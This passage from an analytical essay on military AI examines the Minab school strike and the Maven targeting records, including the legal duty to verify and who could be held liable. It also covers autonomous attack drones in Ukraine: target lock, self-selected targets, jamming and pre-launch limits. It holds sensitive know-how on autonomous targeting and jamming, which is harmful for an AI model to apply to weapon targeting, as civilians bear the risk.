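The strike is the clearest case of a false record among the incidents in this field. Independent evidence contradicted the record, and correcting it would almost certainly have changed the decision. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have been taken off the list if anyone had identified it as a school.

Some deference to Maven probably contributed, because staff who expected it to flag stale information would have taken the absence of a flag as a sign that the information was current. The aircraft experiments did not test this kind of error, an error of omission. The commanders who bypassed the warnings made the opposite mistake by overriding software that was right. As in the Patriot and Vincennes cases, no single instruction about how far to trust machines would have suited both groups.

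Nothing suggests that anyone's concept of a school or a military objective had changed. If a machine did affect a concept at CENTCOM, it was more likely the concept of a "verified" target. An officer might once have called a target verified after comparing it with a recent photograph, and might now use the word for a target that has passed through every stage on the screen. The officials' remarks about reliance on Maven fit this explanation, but they fit equally well with staff who knew what verification meant and had no time to do it. American forces were also using very old target data in Syria long before Maven became central to their planning, so any decline in the standard probably began earlier. To find out whether the concept changed, researchers would need to compare what the same officers required before they approved a target in, say, 2022 and 2026.

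### The duty to verify

Article 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but lawyers widely regard this rule as binding on every state by custom. Another rule requires attackers who are unsure whether a building such as a school is civilian to presume that it is. The duty to verify matters more at Minab because it applies even when attackers have no doubt, and the reviewers were confident that the target was a naval facility.

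How much checking is "feasible" depends on time, resources and conditions. A platoon under fire from a house can do very little to find out who else is inside. Just Security argues that nearly all the conditions at Minab favoured checking, because the building could not move, Iran could not stop anyone from photographing it from space, and unclassified images showed its new use.

The strongest defence is the lack of time. The planners wanted to disable Iran's forces before they could hit back, and Americans might have died if they had delayed. Staff also had more than 1,000 targets to check. Yet no one had forced the United States to attack that many sites on the first day. If an attacker could make checks infeasible by ordering more strikes than its staff can examine, the duty to check would shrink as the attack grew. Commanders could have left the sites with the oldest data for a later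 day. They could also have struck this site at night, which would have spared the children even if the record had stayed wrong. Amnesty International mentions this precaution.

The amount of work was also feasible. If 20 analysts had shared 1,000 targets and worked 12 hours a day for three days, they would have had about 43 minutes for each target, which is enough time to open a current satellite image and search for the address.

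American doctrine also considers good faith, so an attack on a civilian building can satisfy the US reading of the law if the attackers reasonably believed that the building was military. A commander who receives a current file with a hidden error has a good defence that the belief was reasonable, but the defence is much weaker if the commander sees a warning that the file is years old and proceeds anyway to save time.

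### War crime or mistake

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that the strike violated the laws of war and was not a "blameless mistake". Whether it was also a war crime depends on what those responsible knew. Just Security wrote in March that a prosecution under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, would probably fail. The statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and nobody in the chain appeared to have known that the building was a school.

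The UN mission reached a harsher view in September. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, it found that the failure to update the databases and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence", and that the United States had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object. The mission called the attack "indiscriminate". The missiles hit the building they were meant to hit, but an attack is legally indiscriminate if the attacker doesn't direct it at a specific military objective, and there was none in the school.

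The two analyses differ partly because they apply different standards. Human Rights Watch and the mission count recklessness as enough for a war crime, while Just Security doubts that it is enough under the Rome Statute. They also had different facts, since CNN's report about the bypassed warnings came out in July. The report makes recklessness more plausible, because a person who ignores a warning was at least told of a risk. But the warnings were about the age of the data and did not mention a school. If hundreds of targets carried the same warning and nearly all turned out to be military, a commander could say that the risk at any one site had seemed small. With more than 1,000 targets, though, even a small risk at each makes at least one mistake likely.

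### Who could answer for it

The mission attributed awareness of the risk to the United States as a whole. A court trying an individual would have to establish what that person knew, and the knowledge was divided among different people. The analyst who logged the changes in 2019 knew something about the building but, as far as anyone has reported, had no part in the decision to strike it seven years later. The commanders who bypassed the warnings knew that the data was old but apparently not what had changed. Investigators have not publicly identified anyone who knew both that the data was old and what had changed.

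This resembles a responsibility gap, but the difficulty did not come from Maven, which processed the label it received predictably. An army that divides its information among unconnected paper files can have the same difficulty.

Just Security considers dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, the most realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, even if only through negligence. CENTCOM's targeting officers, its lawyers and the approving commanders all helped verify the target. Article 92 applies only to service members, so it would not cover civilian analysts at the DIA, Palantir's engineers or Hegseth, whose cuts removed one of the checks. The Pentagon's inquiry can lead to disciplinary measures, according to Prospect's *The US guided missile attack on a school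 in Minab* (2026), though it may end without any.

Commanders could also be liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Just Security considered such liability unlikely unless someone had specifically warned the commanders that the site was misclassified, and a general alert about old data is not enough.

The state is responsible whether or not a court convicts anyone, and it owes the victims compensation if it broke the law. Families have begun a civil case against the United States in Tehran, where a court held the first hearing in late November, but the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. About two dozen Democratic senators have asked for an unclassified account of what went wrong. Readers could judge from that account whether anyone was derelict in their duty only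 if it named the commanders who bypassed the warnings and described the information about the site on their screens.

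## Drones that complete an attack on their own in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both armies use drones whose software can finish an attack after the operator has lost contact. The main reason is jamming. A pilot who steers a drone by radio needs to receive its video and send commands back, and a strong enough enemy signal can drown out both. This often happens in the last seconds before impact, when an unguided drone will probably miss.

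One way to keep a pilot in control despite jamming is to connect the drone to the pilot by wire. Kramer's *Enter the killer robots* reports that some drones trail a fibre-optic wire that jammers cannot affect. Such a drone can fly no further than its wire reaches.

Jamming gives an attacker a reason to adopt autonomy, as the defence of Kyiv shows. In early autumn 2026, jamming of satellite navigation threw off course about 40 per cent of the Russian drones that attacked the city, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, quoted in *Scutul electronic al Ucrainei, pus la încercare de noile tehnologii rusești* (Dima, 2026). Russia switched to steering drones by radio, which helped it hit bridges and depots in October, and Ukraine built a second system to jam the radio. By 2 December, the drones attacking Kyiv relied mainly on autonomous guidance, Beskrestnov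 said, according to UA.News' *Kyiv is being shelled indiscriminately using the Shahed autonomous guidance system*.

A Russian operator controlling a drone by radio could see the building it was approaching and choose to turn away. Jamming kept the operator from aiming the drone at targets in the city, but it also left no one able to call off the strike. Researchers quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* say they usually need four to six months to develop a countermeasure, while Russia can modify its drones again after two or three months.

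By the time a drone loses its link to the operator, the operator may have chosen a specific object to attack, only an area and a type of object, or none of these.

### The operator picks the object

Most of the software now in use only follows a target that a person has chosen. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in Ukraine's 413th regiment of unmanned systems, described this "target lock" in an interview retold in HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The operator finds and marks a target on the video, and the software then tracks it and corrects the drone's course, even if the video and the command link both fail. Target lock also helps when there is no jamming. For example, the Hornet strike drone communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal and can lose its connection if a steep dive points its antenna away from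 the satellite.

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module that adds this function to different drone models. In October 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital affairs, told Resilience Media that the government wanted to equip "100%" of front-line drones with machine vision and AI. The government's progress is unclear, but target lock was the only use of machine vision that had reached a large scale by August 2026, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026).

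The best-known estimate of success comes from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute. It reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their target from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the number of drones needed per hit would fall from about seven to about 1.3.

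The estimate is rough. CSIS also says strikes are three to four times more likely to succeed, but a rise from 10 to 70 per cent is sevenfold. It notes that precision was not very high, and that Ukrainian forces expected a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a specific point. The figure also does not measure whether the operator marked the right target, since a drone that follows and destroys a civilian van counts as a success.

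Under the definitions discussed in Geneva, a drone with target lock isn't an autonomous weapon, because a person has picked the particular object it attacks. The operator loses the chance to reconsider, though usually only for seconds. If a family car pulls up beside the marked truck then, the operator can't steer the drone away, as a pilot with a working link could.

### The operator picks an area and a type

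In early 2025, Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that full autonomy was "really far" from deployment at the front. That June, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

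That month Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian airbases in trucks and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route with the help of AI, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected a target. People had chosen the airbases and the kind of object to hit there, but in these cases the software apparently selected the individual target and completed the attack.

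The best-documented case since then is a Russian attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A small Molniya drone hit a wall there and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station. Once close, the drone chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, because its developers had trained it to recognise them.

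The evidence is good but incomplete. The drone had no antenna, and none of the roughly six drones in its group was transmitting. This shows that nobody was steering it at the end, but doesn't show that it chose its target, because a drone that dives at fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. The most important evidence is code that, according to Ukrainian officials, lists the kinds of target the drone could recognise. Only the Ukrainian side has described this code. Meduza points out that the wreckage officials showed reporters came from two other drones, not the one that killed the three people.

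Fedorov, who had recently been dismissed as Ukraine's defence minister, said in July that a drone that chooses targets with no radio link to a pilot had carried out test strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but was not in mass production (Kramer 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). LB.ua reports that Ukrainian soldiers have also used the Bumblebee, a drone that can pick out and attack a particular target with or without a pilot. Zhluktenko's statement that all systems now on the battlefield keep people substantially involved is consistent with Fedorov's account only if the Crimean strikes count as tests and not as deployment.

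No public figures show how often these drones hit the right target. Rob Lee, an American military analyst, says automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*. Lee also expects Russia to put AI into many more of its long-range drones and cheap cruise missiles in 2027.

### The drone searches freely

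The evidence is weakest for drones that search for targets without being assigned a particular place or object. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claims that in mid-2024 ten drones near Chasiv Yar cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Ukraine's government has not confirmed this, and its official position is that it does not field such weapons. The article also reports that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack, which is hard to reconcile with its defence ministry's praise for a drone that steers itself to the target.

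Some Russian drones may also search for targets on their own. According to Beskrestnov, cited in Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete*, when jamming stops them from identifying their target, some look for one until their fuel runs out. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, using computers that cost about $100. But a drone circling over Kyiv could be looking for anything that fits its target profile, looking for one particular power station, or lost. People on the ground can't tell which, and "autonomous guidance" may mean just that a drone navigates by itself.

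A drone without a data link also leaves no operator's log and no video of the attack, according to Small Wars Journal. Investigators therefore have little to examine, and the army that launched the drone may not know what it hit.

### Deciding before the launch

If nobody can communicate with a drone during its flight, people can control it only through what they decide beforehand. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that this earlier control deserves more attention. Engineers set the boundaries of the system's behaviour, and planners decide whether to use it in a desert or a city. Trabucco thinks that requiring a person to authorise every attack would defeat the purpose of autonomy, since the machine's advantage is acting faster than people can decide. In Ukraine, the more basic problem with such a rule is that jamming can stop the approval from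 reaching the drone.

As with the munition that searched farmland for radars, the commander mainly chooses what type of target the drone looks for, where it searches and for how long. The type matters because a military lorry is easier to mistake for a civilian vehicle than a tank is.

These drones have to abort attacks automatically. Engineers can make a drone disarm itself or dive into an empty field if it runs out of time, leaves the permitted area or its best target match scores below a threshold. If Beskrestnov is right about the drones over Kyiv, only fuel limits how long some of them search.

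The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) adds other conditions that make an unpredictable weapon easier to accept, such as a small warhead, a short range and software that cannot learn during a mission. One of Miller's examples is trench warfare in a place that civilians left long ago. But Miller would still prohibit weapons that work with the human out of the loop, and would allow only some of those that a person supervises. A drone that has lost its link has no supervisor, so Miller's rule would forbid it from hunting tanks over an abandoned trench line, even though nearly all of the other conditions are met. Jamming makes supervision hardest at the front, where civilians are often fewest.

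#### The effect of a smaller area

Some invented numbers illustrate how much the choice of area matters. Suppose a search area holds 40 civilian vehicles, and the drone's recogniser wrongly matches 1 per cent of civilian vehicles to its target profile. The expected number of wrongful matches per sortie is

40 × 0.01 = 0.4.

If the commander shrinks the area until it holds only four civilian vehicles, the number becomes

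4 × 0.01 = 0.04.

Over 100 sorties, the same software would make about 40 wrongful matches in the larger area and four in the smaller one. A longer search can also increase the number. If another 12 civilian vehicles an hour drive into the smaller area, a one-hour search covers 16 vehicles and the expected number of wrongful matches rises to 0.16 per sortie.

A drone with one warhead can attack only once, so the number of matches overstates the number of attacks. The risk also depends on whether the intended target is there. If the larger area holds no military vehicle, the drone keeps searching, and the chance that at least one of the 40 civilian vehicles triggers an attack is

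1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33 per cent.

If there is also one military vehicle, which the recogniser always matches, and the drone comes across the 41 vehicles in random order, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle first is about 18 per cent. Launching only when a target is known to be present, rather than on a hunch, therefore reduces the risk about as much as halving the number of civilian vehicles would.

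These sums assume that the recogniser's errors are unrelated. If half the farmers in the area drive the same old army lorry, the recogniser may match all their lorries or none. The 1 per cent figure would also come from tests, and smoke, snow or new camouflage could change it. People in Zaporizhzhia now hang plastic sheets at an angle over gas tanks so that drones will not recognise their shape, according to the Slovenian report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*.

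More seriously, the calculations include vehicles but leave out people. A correct match with a military truck counts as a success even if the crew has climbed out to surrender, lies wounded beside it or has parked next to people waiting for a bus. Someone watching live video might notice this, but a commander planning an hour earlier can only estimate how likely it is. That estimate may be adequate for a minefield at night, where hardly anyone goes, but much less adequate for a road that people use to flee.

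### Writing "target" for a machine

A drone cannot search for "a military objective" as the law defines it, so developers have to replace the legal idea with features that a sensor can detect, which Miller calls "non-moral proxies". Miller's example is a rule that permits fire only at two-legged figures who carry weapons, wear uniforms of a certain colour and have no other two-legged figures close by. A soldier given that rule would understand that it is meant to spare bystanders and would hold fire if a child were hiding behind the armed man, whereas a drone would apply only the listed features.

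Miller doubts that such proxies reliably correlate with moral properties. The claim is too strong for some equipment, since nearly every working tank near the front belongs to an army and is a lawful target. It is much more convincing for people, because surrender or injury can change a soldier's status in a moment without changing the uniform.

Both sides have built their target profiles from images. CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, an assessment from early in the war that is now out of date, quotes an unnamed Russian military source as saying that drones would receive a digital catalogue of optical and infrared images of military equipment. Ukraine has more than five million annotated battlefield videos and lets companies from allied countries train AI models on them, provided that it receives the models. Fedorov's aides told Kramer that the technology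 is, for now, mostly for identifying equipment, not soldiers.

The same videos show people running and hiding as a drone closes in. Civilians do this too, and Bubynets was running when the drone exploded in Zaporizhzhia. If developers used such footage to train software that finds soldiers, running from a drone could become one of the features the software uses to identify them.

The propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia show that a target profile can differ greatly from the legal idea of a target. A tank has the same shape at a roadside station as at an army's fuel depot, so the profile could not distinguish civilian from military use. People had already decided that question when they chose to attack the station. If the recogniser had worked better, the drone might have hit the propane and killed more people.

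According to Kramer, nobody outside Russia knows why its forces chose petrol stations for these tests. It may be because their tanks and pumps have standard shapes that software recognises easily. If so, the planners chose places to attack based on what the software could recognise, and the machine influenced what the army treated as a target. That would not necessarily mean that anyone's concept of a target had changed, because planners can choose an easy test object without believing that it is a proper target. Russian forces were also attacking civilian sites with piloted drones long before these tests.

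### Would autonomous drones harm fewer civilians?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so its designers can make it hold fire whenever the target's identification is uncertain. It also doesn't become angry, frightened or vengeful.

The record of human pilots in Ukraine gives this argument some force, because it shows that human control does not protect civilians from an operator who wants to hit them. Human Rights Watch found that drone attacks in the city of Kherson killed at least 30 civilians and injured 483 between May and mid-December 2024. Russian forces were increasingly attacking civilians with small drones that people steer by hand. A researcher quoted by The Kyiv Independent said of an operator who steers a long-range drone into a building, "If it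 is a civilian site, he knows what he is hitting and how."

Replacing that human with software would not protect them either if the same army programs the drone. A robot that never disobeys is safer than a vengeful soldier when orders are lawful, but it would also carry out criminal orders that a reluctant soldier might refuse. Markus Reisner, an Austrian colonel, points out that a pilot can hesitate or change their mind at the last moment, and doubts that a machine will ever be capable of mercy. Nobody has counted how often pilots in Ukraine turn away, so the effect of losing that restraint is unknown.

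Some later defenders of autonomous drones compare them with shells and unguided bombs, which cannot detect what they are about to hit. They argue that a weapon that can check before it strikes, even imperfectly, should be safer. Kramer reports that some experts would therefore require future weapons to have AI. This is a good argument where a drone replaces a shell. But Fedorov estimates that drones already cause about 95 per cent of Russian casualties along the front. If so, an autonomous drone there will more often replace a drone with a pilot watching its video, and the comparison with artillery is less relevant.

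The opposing argument is that nobody can fully predict what a trained system will do, so its developers can't list in advance the cases where it will fail. Some Ukrainian specialists share this concern. One expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* wants an operator to guide a drone to the target area before it begins its own search. The expert warned that an error during an unsupervised 200-kilometre flight could make the drone a threat to civilians or friendly troops. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, said in the same article that the software compares images with stored examples but does not understand a situation as an operator does.

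Unpredictability is a matter of degree, as Miller accepts, and human pilots are not fully predictable either. An army could compare piloted and autonomous drones by recording what each hits on similar stretches of road, including every civilian vehicle. It would need a second drone to film the autonomous drone's attacks, because the autonomous drone has no link to send back video. Neither army has published such a comparison.

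Developers and their supporters in Ukraine tend to give other reasons for autonomy. LB.ua headlined its interview with Maksym Savanevskyi, The Fourth Law's communications director, "It is already impossible to stop the development". The company sells this technology, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but how quickly both sides have adapted to each other's jamming supports it. Fedorov compares autonomous weapons with nuclear ones, arguing that countries that have them will be protected, and told Kramer that "the risks are not as high as you think". His main argument, which is a serious moral one for an outnumbered army defending its own country, is that machines should do the fighting so that Ukrainian soldiers survive.

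How much autonomy this reason justifies depends on what each increase in autonomy adds. Drones can achieve the large gain in successful strikes that CSIS reported without choosing their own targets, because target lock keeps a drone on the target its pilot chose even when the signal is jammed. Letting drones search for targets themselves would also protect pilots, whom both armies now hunt, and let one person launch many drones at once. An army can get most of those benefits by sending drones after tanks in a small area it has recently photographed. Letting a drone search a city until its fuel runs out adds little to the safety of the soldiers who launched it and puts nearly all of the risk on the people below.
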